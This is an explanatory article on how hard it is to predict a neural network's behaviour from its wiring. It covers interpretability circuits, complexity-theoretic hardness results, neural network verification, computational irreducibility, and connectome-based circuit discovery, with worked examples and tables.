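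Sparse models come closest to being understood without examples of the tasks they perform. The four main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have understood this circuit without such examples. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts brackets, whose six main channels have 283 connections. Researchers can also use weights to estimate a network's average output without identifying any circuits.

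### Forecasts for new inputs

Gao and colleagues tested a prediction made from the bracket circuit. The model has to end a Python list with one closing bracket if the list is simple, or two if it is a list within a list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head makes the model write two brackets if the average is above a threshold. The following results apply this rule to invented numbers, with a threshold of 0.15.

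| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model writes | Correct number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Simple list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two | One |

The last two rows are mistakes. The long list has so many tokens that the average falls below the threshold, and the bracket in the comment raises the average although it is not part of the list. The full model made both mistakes when the researchers tested it on these kinds of text. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, although the circuit came from a sparse one. The researchers predicted the mistakes from how the network works before testing the inputs, but the task is very simple and they chose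 the circuit because it looked easy to understand.

Drori's experiments show how such a forecast can go wrong. In one task, a sentence mentions two people and the model has to refer back to the first as "him" or "her". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which one person was male and the other female. A circuit can get these right by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it could not have relied on the second method. Yet many of the 77 circuits that passed the original test were wrong on nearly all of them. Anyone forecasting the model's behaviour from one of those circuits would have predicted errors it didn't make. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their bracket forecast on the full model.

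In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues predicted networks' behaviour without identifying a full circuit. They trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks in which several rules fit the training data perfectly but give different answers on new kinds of input. Each network's attention patterns on familiar inputs let them predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones.

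When they disabled the attention patterns, however, they found that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted. The pattern reliably indicated the rule but did not cause it. A forecaster would therefore probably have to learn which patterns indicate which rules from similar networks already tested on the new inputs. Few people could train hundreds of copies of a large language model to do this, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures on new kinds of input as a significant challenge for interpretability.

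## How much computation does prediction from the wiring take?

Computing a network's next state takes little computation if the network is completely specified. If all N units connect to each other, updating each unit takes N multiplications, one for each incoming weight, so one step takes about N². For 302 units, the number of neurons in the worm C. elegans, that is about 91,000 multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a millisecond. Real nervous systems require fewer because most of the possible connections do not exist.

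Other questions about the same network can take far longer to answer, such as whether a particular unit will ever switch on or whether any input could switch it on.

### A counter that runs for 37 years

A network can count in binary. At each step, the last digit flips between 0 and 1, and any other digit flips if all the digits to its right are 1. With three digits, the count goes 000, 001, 010, 011, 100 and so on up to 111, then starts again. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) shows how to build such a counter from on/off units with at most six connections each. One unit represents each digit, and helper units compute which digits should flip and keep the digits synchronized. In this design, a 60-digit counter needs about 4,000 helper units.

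Suppose an output unit switches on when all 60 digits are 1. Starting from zero, the counter takes 2^60 − 1 steps to reach that point, or about 1.15 × 10^18. A computer simulating a billion steps a second would need about 37 years to get there, and the output unit would stay off until then.

Anyone who knows that the network is a counter can skip the simulation. The state after T steps is T written in binary (or, once the counter has started again, the remainder when T is divided by 2^60). After 1,000 steps, for example, the last ten digits are 1111101000 and the other 50 are 0. This method is much faster than simulation, which takes 37 years. Proving that a question is hard requires showing that every possible method of answering it is slow.

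### Four levels of difficulty

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the computation needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A "problem" here is a family of similar questions, such as whether the output unit will ever switch on, with one question for each network of a certain type.

A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as N² or N³. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check within such a time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C", can each be set to true or false so that all the conditions hold. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but with 100 variables there are 2^100 candidates. PSPACE contains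 the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. If a problem is undecidable, no program gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

The "complete" problems of a class are its hardest, because a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in it.

| Difficulty | Question about a network |
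| --- | --- |
| In P | What is the next state? |
| NP-complete | Can any input to a network without loops produce a given output? |
| PSPACE-complete | Starting from a given state, will a unit in a network of on/off units ever switch on? |
| Undecidable | The same question, if activities can be fractions of unlimited precision |

Most computer scientists believe that P, NP and PSPACE are all different. If they are, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem. This is called worst-case hardness, and most instances could still be easy.

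### Will the output unit ever switch on?

Sharma and Srivastava proved that this question is PSPACE-complete for networks of on/off units that all update at once, starting with only a designated input unit on. They call the problem "Neural-Circuit-Simulation", which is a little misleading, because simulating such a network for a given number of steps is easy. The difficulty comes from having to determine whether something ever happens, rather than whether it happens within a given number of steps.

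One half of the proof shows that a moderate amount of memory is enough for prediction. A network of N on/off units has 2^N states, so within 2^N steps it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. A computer can therefore run the network for 2^N steps and check whether the output unit switches on. The computer only has to store the current state and the number of steps taken, which requires about 2N bits.

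The other half shows that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE. It starts from a known PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether statements like "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ" are true when each variable is 0 or 1. (This one is true, but swapping the order to "there is a y that differs from every x" makes it false.) Sharma and Srivastava turn each statement into a network in which a counter runs through every combination of values for the variables and other units check the condition for each.

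In the example, the counter shows x and y as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the condition is false, true, true and false. Helper units track whether some y has made the condition true for the current x, and whether this has happened for every x. If it has, the output unit switches on. For a statement with 60 variables, the counter takes 2^60 steps, but the network stays small. A fast way to tell whether the output unit ever switches on would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

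The result holds even if all weights are whole numbers from −2 to 2 and no unit has more than six connections. But it requires loops, because in a network without them, a signal passes through each unit once and the question is in P.

### Networks that can run any program

The question becomes undecidable if a unit's activity can be any fraction between 0 and 1. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) proved that a network of fewer than 100,000 such units can run any computer program. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann, 1992) reduced the number to about 1,000.

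The proof shows how a network can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols, 0 or 1, on an unlimited tape. A network has a fixed number of units, so it needs a way to store a tape of any length. Siegelmann and Sontag's solution was to put the whole tape into the activity of a few units. One number holds the symbols to the left of the machine's current position and another holds the rest, with the nearest symbol first in each. If the symbols are u_1, u_2 and so on, the number is

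s = Σ_i (2u_i + 1) / 4^i

The symbols 1, 0, 1 give s = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or about 0.859. The number s is at least 3/4 if the nearest symbol is 1 and at most 1/2 if it is 0. A unit can therefore read the nearest symbol exactly by computing 4s − 2, then replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.

The network also uses simple arithmetic to remove or add a symbol. Removing the nearest symbol u changes s to 4s − 2u − 1, which in the example gives 0.4375, the code for the sequence 0, 1. Adding a symbol u changes s to (s + 2u + 1)/4. To move along the tape, the network removes a symbol from one number and adds it to the other. A fixed set of other units holds the machine's rules.

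*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that undecidability follows from a result Alan Turing published in 1937. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would stop, and then did the opposite. Suppose a network runs a program and switches on its output unit when the program stops. A general method for predicting whether the output unit will ever switch on would also determine whether any program stops, which is impossible. This applies even to a single network with fixed, known weights, because changing its starting state changes the program it runs.

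The theorem assumes unlimited precision and time. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that this is quite different from how engineers use neural networks. Each symbol on the tape takes two bits, so a standard 64-bit number, with 53 bits of precision, can hold only 26 symbols. In a brain, noise of one part in a thousand would reduce that to about five symbols. Errors also quadruple whenever the network removes a symbol, so the construction is as sensitive to small disturbances as the chaotic networks described earlier.

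Limiting the precision removes the undecidability. A network on a real computer has a finite number of states, so it must eventually repeat itself, like a network of on/off units. Restricting the weights can have the same effect. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), networks of this kind with whole-number weights are equivalent to machines with a fixed number of states.

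### Proving something about every input

Many artificial networks have no loops, so computing their output for one input is quick. Ruling out bad outputs for all inputs is difficult. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that deciding whether any input within a given range produces an output within another given range is NP-complete. Their result is for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

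Their proof turns satisfiability into a question about a network. Each input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x stands for "not x". For each condition, the network computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))

where the q's are the condition's three parts. If at least one part is true, y is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The network then adds up the y's. With 20 conditions, the total reaches 20 only if all of them hold, so asking whether any input gives an output of 20 is the same as asking whether the conditions can all be true together.

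Fractional inputs could make this fail. If every input is 0.5, the three parts of each condition add up to 1.5, so every y is 1, whether or not there is a solution made of 0s and 1s. The network therefore needs an extra part that rules out fractions. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the original version of this part did not rule them out, and replaced it with one that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues also repaired their own proof. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

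Sälzer and Lange also showed why "yes" answers are easy to check. Once someone specifies which ReLUs are on, each one either passes on its input unchanged or outputs 0, so the whole network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. The difficulty is the number of possible on/off patterns, which for a network of 300 ReLUs is 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

In practice, a verifier (a program that attempts such proofs) can avoid most of these patterns. If a ReLU's total input stays between 0.2 and 0.9 for all the inputs in question, the ReLU is always on, and the verifier can ignore the case where it is off. The verifier might have to consider both cases only if the total could be positive or negative, say between −0.3 and 0.5.

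Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. It proved several safety properties while splitting far fewer than 300 ReLUs into cases. The time depended heavily on the range of inputs. For one input, it took six seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 would alter the advice, but about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

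Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 of them. The competition still includes the collision-avoidance networks, but it now allows 116 seconds for each property, whereas some originally took days. It also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of its tests vary only a single pixel. Its vision transformers, which have an architecture similar to that of language models, had only two or three layers because the team that proposed them made them smaller to keep verification manageable. A verifier's "proof" also depends on its code being correct, and eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence.

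A verifier also needs an exact description of the outputs to rule out. For a collision-avoidance network, a few inequalities are enough, but nobody knows how to write an exact description of "a harmful answer" from a language model.

### Verification with loops

Prediction is particularly hard when a network has loops and the question covers a range of starting states. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied ReLU networks only four units wide that repeatedly receive their own output as input. They asked whether any starting state in one region ever leads to a state in another, and found that the difficulty depends on how many steps are allowed.

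If the limit on the number of steps grows only in proportion to the length of the problem's description, the question is NP-complete. If the limit can be exponentially larger, like the counter's 2^60 steps, the question is complete for a class called NEXP. Mathematicians have proved, without assuming that P and NP differ, that no NEXP-complete problem is in P. With no limit, the question is undecidable.

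The proof uses the same base-4 tape as Siegelmann and Sontag's. However, most points in a region of starting states are not valid tapes, and the network might reach the target from one of them by accident. Bournez and colleagues therefore use the fourth unit to detect invalid tapes. Its activity rises above zero as soon as the network reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero, and the target region includes only states in which this unit's activity is zero.

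Existing verifiers also have difficulty with loops in practice. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that earlier methods cannot effectively verify recurrent networks that control agents. One approach turns the network into a simpler machine with a finite number of states, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the network's internal state. Another tracks every state the agent could reach, which becomes infeasible over long runs. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) shows that a network without loops of its own can be just as difficult to verify if it controls something whose state feeds back into it. It shows this by making such a system imitate a simple computer.

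### Computational irreducibility

Since the 1980s, Stephen Wolfram has argued for a much broader claim, which he calls computational irreducibility. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) describes it as the principle that predicting most non-trivial systems takes roughly as many steps as the systems themselves take. Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that update according to simple rules. In the best-known ones, each cell is on or off and responds only to itself and its two neighbours, so they resemble networks with very regular wiring.

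Complexity classes do not apply to a single network with a single starting state, because the answer is "yes" or "no", and one of two very short programs prints it correctly. Irreducibility is supposed to apply to a single run, which makes it more relevant to someone predicting one particular network, but also much harder to establish. The PSPACE theorem is proved for a precisely defined set of networks and one question about them. Wolfram's principle is about "most" systems, and *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) describes it as a conjecture that lacked a robust formal definition.

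Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, proposed a definition of computational irreducibility and proved that if a system meets it, no method can find the system's nth state faster than simulation. Whether a particular system meets the definition must be shown separately. *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) argues that anything able to run every program must be irreducible. But a network that can run every program can also run a counter, whose nth state can be calculated without simulating the steps before it. Being able to run every program rules out a shortcut that works for all starting states, but it gives little information about whether a shortcut exists for the particular starting state a forecaster cares about.

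Some of Wolfram's evidence comes from exhaustive searches of very small computing machines. In one case, he found a machine that takes exponential time to solve a problem, checked that no machine with four or fewer internal states does substantially better, and conjectured that no larger machine does either. Scott Aaronson objects in *Book Review* that a crucial drawback of such searches is that larger machines soon become too complex to analyse. Failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. The counter, for example, has a shortcut that someone who only watches it run could easily miss.

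More recently, Wolfram argued in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* that machine learning and biological evolution are both fundamentally connected to irreducibility. If he is right, there may often be no description of a trained network's behaviour much simpler than the network itself. The circuit for counting brackets is a small counterexample, since researchers used a simple rule to predict the network's mistakes, but it may not be typical of what large models do.

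Even if a network's computation were completely irreducible, someone with the full specification could still predict a single run, but the prediction would take about as much computation as the run itself. For a language model's answer to one prompt, this usually takes seconds.

### Do real networks resemble the hard cases?

Mathematicians built the networks in these proofs to contain counters, tapes and logical conditions, and training or evolution may rarely produce anything similar. The best evidence on whether it does comes from verifiers. In a test that Ladner and colleagues describe, a leading verifier had 1,000 seconds to check each of 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or 5%. Most instances were therefore much easier than the worst case. But the researchers had trained these classifiers to be provably robust, and the verifier still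 ran out of time on 14% of the properties for one of them.

How hard a network is to verify depends on how it is built as well as on what it computes. The competition includes networks that a program called Relusplitter has rewritten to be harder to verify while giving exactly the same outputs. Bournez and colleagues caution that their worst-case results do not by themselves explain how verifiers perform on trained networks.

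Some networks have properties that rule out the hard constructions. If each step at least halves the distance between any two states, any two runs are less than a thousandth as far apart after ten steps as they were at the start. The network therefore settles towards the same resting state wherever it began. Such a network can't store a long tape, because reading the tape requires small differences to grow. Bournez and colleagues believe that even a weaker condition, that differences never grow, would rule out the NEXP and undecidable cases, but they have not proved it.

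There is little direct evidence for animals, because nobody has a complete specification of a nervous system to test. Some circuits clearly take little computation to predict. The pyloric rhythm of a crab's stomach repeats about once a second, so one cycle is enough to predict the next hour as long as conditions stay the same.

### Short runs and approximate answers

Real networks also run for far fewer than 2^60 steps. A worm lives for about three weeks, which is 1.8 billion steps for a model that updates 1,000 times a second. Simulating the 7,283 connections in Sar and colleagues' model for that long would take about 1.3 × 10^13 multiplications, which a computer doing a billion a second could finish in under four hours. A realistic model of each neuron would take far more computation, but the amount would still grow only in proportion to the worm's lifespan. So neither PSPACE-hardness nor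 undecidability is much of an obstacle to predicting an animal's behaviour from a single starting state and known inputs.

Short runs help less with claims about every input. Verifying that a ReLU network has a given property is NP-complete, even though the signal passes through the network only once.

Approximate answers are often good enough, and they can take far less computation. Sampling can show roughly how often a network falls silent, even if proving that it never does so is infeasible. Sampling works for averages, but approximating the worst case can be as hard as finding it exactly. Bournez and colleagues proved this for their narrow networks, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Estimating the most extreme output to within any margin smaller than 0.25 is NP-hard for short runs and undecidable if the number of steps has no limit. A company can therefore use sampling to estimate how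 often its model fails, but it may have no quick way to find out, even approximately, how badly the model could fail.

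## How hard is it to find the parts responsible for a behaviour?

People who study networks usually want to predict a behaviour and also to find the units that produce it, so that they know which units to silence, repair or edit. They can look for a small set of units that still produces the behaviour when all the others are removed, or for a small set whose removal stops it.

Removing units one at a time can fail to find the parts responsible for a behaviour, even in a network of six on/off units. Suppose unit 1 detects a stimulus, unit 6 produces the response, and two paths connect them, one through units 2 and 3 and the other through units 4 and 5. Every connection has a weight of +1 and every bias is −0.5, so a unit switches on if any unit that feeds it is on. While the stimulus keeps unit 1 on, removing any one of the middle units leaves unit 6 on, because the other path still activates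 it. Removing one unit from each path switches unit 6 off.

| Units removed | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Any one of 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Yes |
| 2 and 3, or 4 and 5 | Yes |
| One unit from each path | No |

Removing unit 1 or unit 6 also stops the response, but this doesn't show what happens between them. Removing any one of the four middle units has no effect, so they appear to do nothing when tested one at a time.

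If either of two separate paths can produce a response, removing any one unit between stimulus and response won't stop it, so experimenters have to test pairs. If there were ten such paths, they would have to remove at least ten of these units to stop the response, and a network of 302 units has about 1.5 × 10^18 groups of ten.

### More experiments than a lifetime allows

Anyone with the wiring diagram of the six-unit network would immediately see both paths. In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) asked whether a connectome always helps this much. Ramaswamy imagined an experimenter who studies one behaviour in one animal with better tools than anyone has. The experimenter knows the connectome, can stimulate or silence any set of neurons while recording all of them, and can tell after each experiment whether the animal performed the behaviour correctly.

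Ramaswamy listed six questions that someone who fully understood the behaviour should be able to answer quickly. Three are about sets of neurons that are sufficient for the behaviour, such as the smallest one, and three are about neurons that are necessary for it. The answers are easy to find for the six-unit network. Its smallest sufficient sets are {1, 2, 3, 6} and {1, 4, 5, 6}. Only units 1 and 6 belong to every sufficient set, and there are four pairs of middle units whose removal stops the response. For nervous systems in general, Ramaswamy proved that, unless P = NP, no method can always answer even one of the six questions with a manageable number of experiments.

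The proof for sufficient sets starts from an NP-complete problem, deciding whether a crowd contains k people who all know each other. Ramaswamy turns the crowd into a nervous system with one neuron per person, and connects two neurons if the people they represent know each other. A sensory neuron makes all of these neurons fire once. Each then fires a second time only if at least k − 1 of the neurons connected to it fired the first time. A motor neuron produces the behaviour if all the neurons representing people fire at once, or if k of them fire twice.

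If the experimenter silences all but k of the crowd's neurons, the behaviour survives only if each of the k is connected to all the others. So a sufficient set of k neurons exists exactly when some k people in the crowd all know each other. For 100 people and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 groups to try, which would take around 550,000 years at one per second. The connectome is the list of who knows whom, so it contains the answer, but the answer is hard to find.

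If P and NP differ, Ramaswamy's proof rules out methods in which the amount of work grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons. Ramaswamy says the number of experiments must grow exponentially, which is slightly too strong, because ruling out everything short of exponential growth takes a stronger assumption. The work also includes the calculations needed to choose the experiments. Someone with a complete specification of the network could calculate the answer without doing any experiments, but the calculation would take too long.

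One of the six questions is how many minimal sets of k neurons stop the behaviour when silenced. This stays hard to answer even in a circuit with k separate modules, although biologists had suggested that modular circuits might be easier to understand.

The number of possible experiments is small by comparison. Most of the animals Ramaswamy considered have more neurons than seconds in their lives. A person who lives 80 years has 86 billion neurons but only about 2.5 billion seconds, so even at one neuron per second there would not be time to silence each neuron once. The worm is an exception. Its three-week life would allow about 60,000 experiments at one every 30 seconds, the pace at which Randi and colleagues activated neurons. That is enough to silence each of the 45,451 pairs of neurons, but not each of the 4.5 million groups of three.

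### Full access does not remove the difficulty

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) found mathematically, in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, that full access to an artificial network does not make the basic search for circuits fast in general. Engineers can read every weight in such a network and silence its units thousands of times a second, so many researchers expect artificial networks to be much easier to reverse-engineer than brains. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extends the analysis to many other searches. Both papers concern multilayer perceptrons, which also form part of every transformer.

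A sufficient circuit is a set of units that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed. If M is the network and C the circuit, a local sufficient circuit has to match the network on a particular input x:

there is a C of at most u units such that C(x) = M(x)

A global sufficient circuit has to match it on every input:

there is a C of at most u units such that, for every x, C(x) = M(x)

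Deciding whether a local circuit exists is NP-complete. Deciding whether a global one exists is complete for Σ₂, a harder class that lies between NP and PSPACE, because a proposed global circuit is harder to check. A local circuit only has to match the network on one input, so checking it takes one run of each. A global circuit has to match on every input, and a network with 100 on/off inputs has 2^100 possible inputs, or about 10^30. Even a machine that could instantly check a circuit against all of them would still have to search through the possible circuits.

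| What to find | For given inputs | For all inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small set of units that suffices | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| A small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP |
| A small set that shares a unit with every sufficient circuit | At least as hard as NP | At least as hard as NP |
| Units that respond to one group of inputs but not another | In P | Unknown |

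The last search is easy because each unit can be tested separately. It shows which units respond to something, but not whether they affect the output.

Finding the responsible parts can be hard even in a network with few layers, as the proof for local circuits shows. The proof again uses people who know each other, and its network has four layers however large the crowd: an input unit, a unit for each person, a unit for each pair who know each other, and an output unit. A pair's unit switches on only if both people's units are on, and the output unit switches on only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair units are on.

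For example, suppose that A, B and C all know each other and that D knows only C. With k = 3, the network has ten units, and the output unit needs three of the four pairs. The pairs AB, BC and AC involve three people, but any other three pairs involve all four people. The smallest sufficient circuit therefore has eight units, and finding it amounts to finding the three people who all know each other.

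Searching only for small circuits doesn't help either. A network of 1,000 units has about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of ten units. Adolfi and colleagues proved, under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP, that no algorithm can find circuits of every size in time proportional to a fixed power of the network's size, even if the constant of proportionality can grow with the circuit's size.

### Why settling for nearly the smallest circuit is also hard

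People often avoid a hard search by accepting an answer close to the best. For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues proved that no fast method can guarantee a circuit within, say, five units of the smallest. They joined six copies of a network so that a sufficient circuit for the whole must contain a sufficient circuit for each copy. If the circuit for the whole has at most five unnecessary units, at least one copy has none. A fast method with this guarantee would therefore find the smallest circuit for a single copy, which is the original hard problem.

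They also ruled out a fast method that can get within whatever percentage of the smallest size is chosen, however small. This leaves open a fast method that guarantees a circuit at most, for instance, twice the smallest size. They ruled out fast methods that are nearly always right too, but by a standard so strict that a method that failed on one network in a hundred could still exist.

### A question with a fast answer

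Ramaswamy also found that a more modest goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, takes very few experiments. This is a sufficient circuit with at least one unit whose removal is known to stop the circuit from working. The other units may or may not be necessary.

A breaking point is a unit whose removal makes a working circuit fail. To find one, an experimenter lists the units in any order and removes them from the start of the list. The behaviour occurs when nothing is removed and disappears when everything is. The experimenter first removes half the list. If the circuit still works, there is a breaking point in the second half, and if it fails, there is one in the first half. The experimenter keeps halving the range in this way until it contains a single unit. The circuit works with every earlier unit on the list removed, but fails when this one is removed too.

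If the order for the six-unit network is 2, 4, 3, 5, 1, 6, the search takes three tests.

| Test | Units removed | Units left | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 4, 3 | 1, 5, 6 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5, 6 | No |

The resulting circuit contains units 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and unit 4 is its breaking point. Unit 3 is useless in this circuit because nothing switches it on without unit 2. Unit 4 is necessary only within the circuit, since removing it from the full network has no effect.

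Each test halves the remaining stretch of the list, so the search would take about nine experiments in the worm and about 37 in a brain with 100 billion neurons. However, the circuit it finds may be too large to be of much use. If silencing more than a hundredth of a brain always stopped the behaviour, the circuit would contain at least 99% of the neurons. Adolfi and colleagues adapted the method to multilayer perceptrons, where listing the units that seem least important first tends to give smaller circuits.

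### Circuits that pass their tests and fail elsewhere

A common automated method removes one part of a model at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues point out that this method runs so quickly that it can't be expected to solve the hard problems, but that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this explains why researchers often find circuits that look convincing but contain unnecessary units, depend on the settings of the search, or stop matching the model outside the test data.

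The last of these can happen even if the search works perfectly. Suppose the two paths in the six-unit network responded to different words, "film" and "movie", and every test sentence contained both. Either path alone would match the network on every one. A search would keep one path and discard the other, and the remaining circuit would fail on sentences that contained only the discarded path's word. Many of Drori's pronoun circuits failed in a similar way when both people in a sentence had the same gender.

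A circuit that matches the network on the tested inputs can fail on others. We can't rely on a better search to fix this, because complexity theory shows that finding a small circuit that matches the network on every input is harder than finding one that matches it on the tested inputs.

Redundant paths also make circuits incomplete. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues use the term "OR gate" for the point where such paths meet, because either input is enough. Searches that remove connections from a working model tend to keep only some of an OR gate's inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore also start with a run on an altered prompt, where the behaviour is absent, and restore connections to see which bring it back. In the six-unit network, restoring either unit 3's or unit 5's effect on unit 6 would bring back the response, so this search finds both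 paths. It misses connections that work only in combination, but the removal search finds those.

Chen and colleagues used both searches on GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found that removing a single connection from an OR gate hardly changed the output. This largely follows from their method, which classified connections as OR gates when the restoring search found them and the removal search did not. More informatively, they report that OR gates usually link backup paths with the same function. Their method avoids testing every combination of connections, which would take too long.

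### Are trained networks easier?

All the hardness results are about the worst case, and training may never produce a network with a hidden puzzle about who knows whom. Redundancy could even make sufficient circuits so common that simple searches find them. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but note a drawback, which is that each of the many circuits would be a rival explanation of the same behaviour. They also think the evidence so far is against trained networks being easy to search, because existing methods often disagree or find unfaithful circuits. Those failures don't show that every fast method would fail. Gao and colleagues' circuit of nine connections suggests that training can at least be designed to make the search easier.

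Another reply is that NP-complete problems are often solvable in practice. The search for local circuits is NP-complete, so researchers can translate it into a satisfiability problem and use programs that computer scientists have spent decades improving. This doesn't work for global circuits unless the complexity class of that search turns out to be the same as NP.

Researchers can also narrow the question to a few units. Suppose they suspect 20 units and want to know whether the network's output on one input would stay the same if any five of them were removed. There are 15,504 sets of five to test, however large the rest of the network is. That number grows quickly with the number of suspected units, so researchers need a good idea of which units to test.

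### Circuits with a proof

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a verifier to check circuits in small vision networks. They joined each network to a copy containing only the circuit and gave both the same image. The verifier had to prove that the two outputs would stay close for every small change to any of three starting images. To find each circuit, they removed components one at a time, making each removal only if the verifier could prove that the smaller circuit still met this condition.

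They compared this with the same search using only the three images as a test. The components were single neurons in the digit network and filters (groups of units that apply the same weights across an image) in the others. The times and circuit sizes are averages.

| Network's task | Components | Time, tested (seconds) | Time, proved (seconds) | Circuit size, tested | Circuit size, proved | Tested circuits that held up |
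| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guiding an aircraft on the ground | 8 | 0.01 | 180 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 0.31 | 612 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.11 | 991 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 0.23 | 2,971 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |

The last column shows the share of tested circuits that the verifier found to match the network throughout the range. All the proved circuits matched, as the method requires. Most of the tested circuits stopped matching after tiny changes to the images they had worked on. The proved circuits were only slightly larger than the tested ones. The guarantee covers only small changes to three images, so these are not global circuits.

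Removing a component usually means setting it to zero, a value it may never take in the working network. Hadad and colleagues therefore also searched for circuits that kept working whatever values the removed components took in response to images in the range. This search averaged up to about 90 minutes per circuit for the largest network.

### How small is "minimal"?

A proof that a circuit works does not show that it is the smallest one that works. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network has two on/off inputs, x and y, and six units. Unit A copies y, and units B and C both copy x. Units D and E are on when x and y differ, and unit F is always off. The output is on when an odd number of units are on, so it always equals y.

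| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one unit breaks it | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | B, D |
| Smallest | No smaller circuit works | A |

A search that removes one unit at a time from the full network can discard only F. It then stops at A, B, C, D and E because removing any one of these breaks the circuit, even though A works by itself. The search can't stop too early like this if adding units never breaks a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues proved that this holds for their strictest requirement, under the demanding condition that any mixture of activity from different inputs could also arise from a single input.

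When the property holds, they can also use the sets of units whose removal breaks the network to look for the smallest circuit. It is the smallest set that contains at least one unit from each of these sets. In the network with two redundant paths, removing unit 1 or unit 6 stops the response, and so does removing any of the pairs 2 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, or 3 and 5. A sufficient circuit must therefore contain units 1 and 6 and at least one unit from each pair. The smallest such circuits are the two complete paths, units 1, 2, 3 and 6 and units 1, 4, 5 and 6.

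Hadad and colleagues applied this to the digit network. They tested the removal of up to three neurons at a time and used a solver for NP-complete problems for the rest. In some runs, this proved that a circuit was the smallest possible. With 31 neurons, there are at most 4,991 sets of up to three to test, and each test requires its own proof. For the roughly 10,000 parts that Bushnaq and colleagues found in a small language model, there would be about 170 billion such sets.

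## Can behaviour be estimated from the weights without running the network?

People who have a network's weights often want a number that describes its behaviour over many inputs, such as its average output, the probability of a rare failure, or its guaranteed minimum accuracy. They usually run the network on random inputs and average the results. A calculation from the weights could take less computation, and for very rare failures it may be the only practical option. Exact verification is hard in the worst case, but an estimate can be slightly wrong, so faster methods may be possible.

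### One unit, by formula and by sampling

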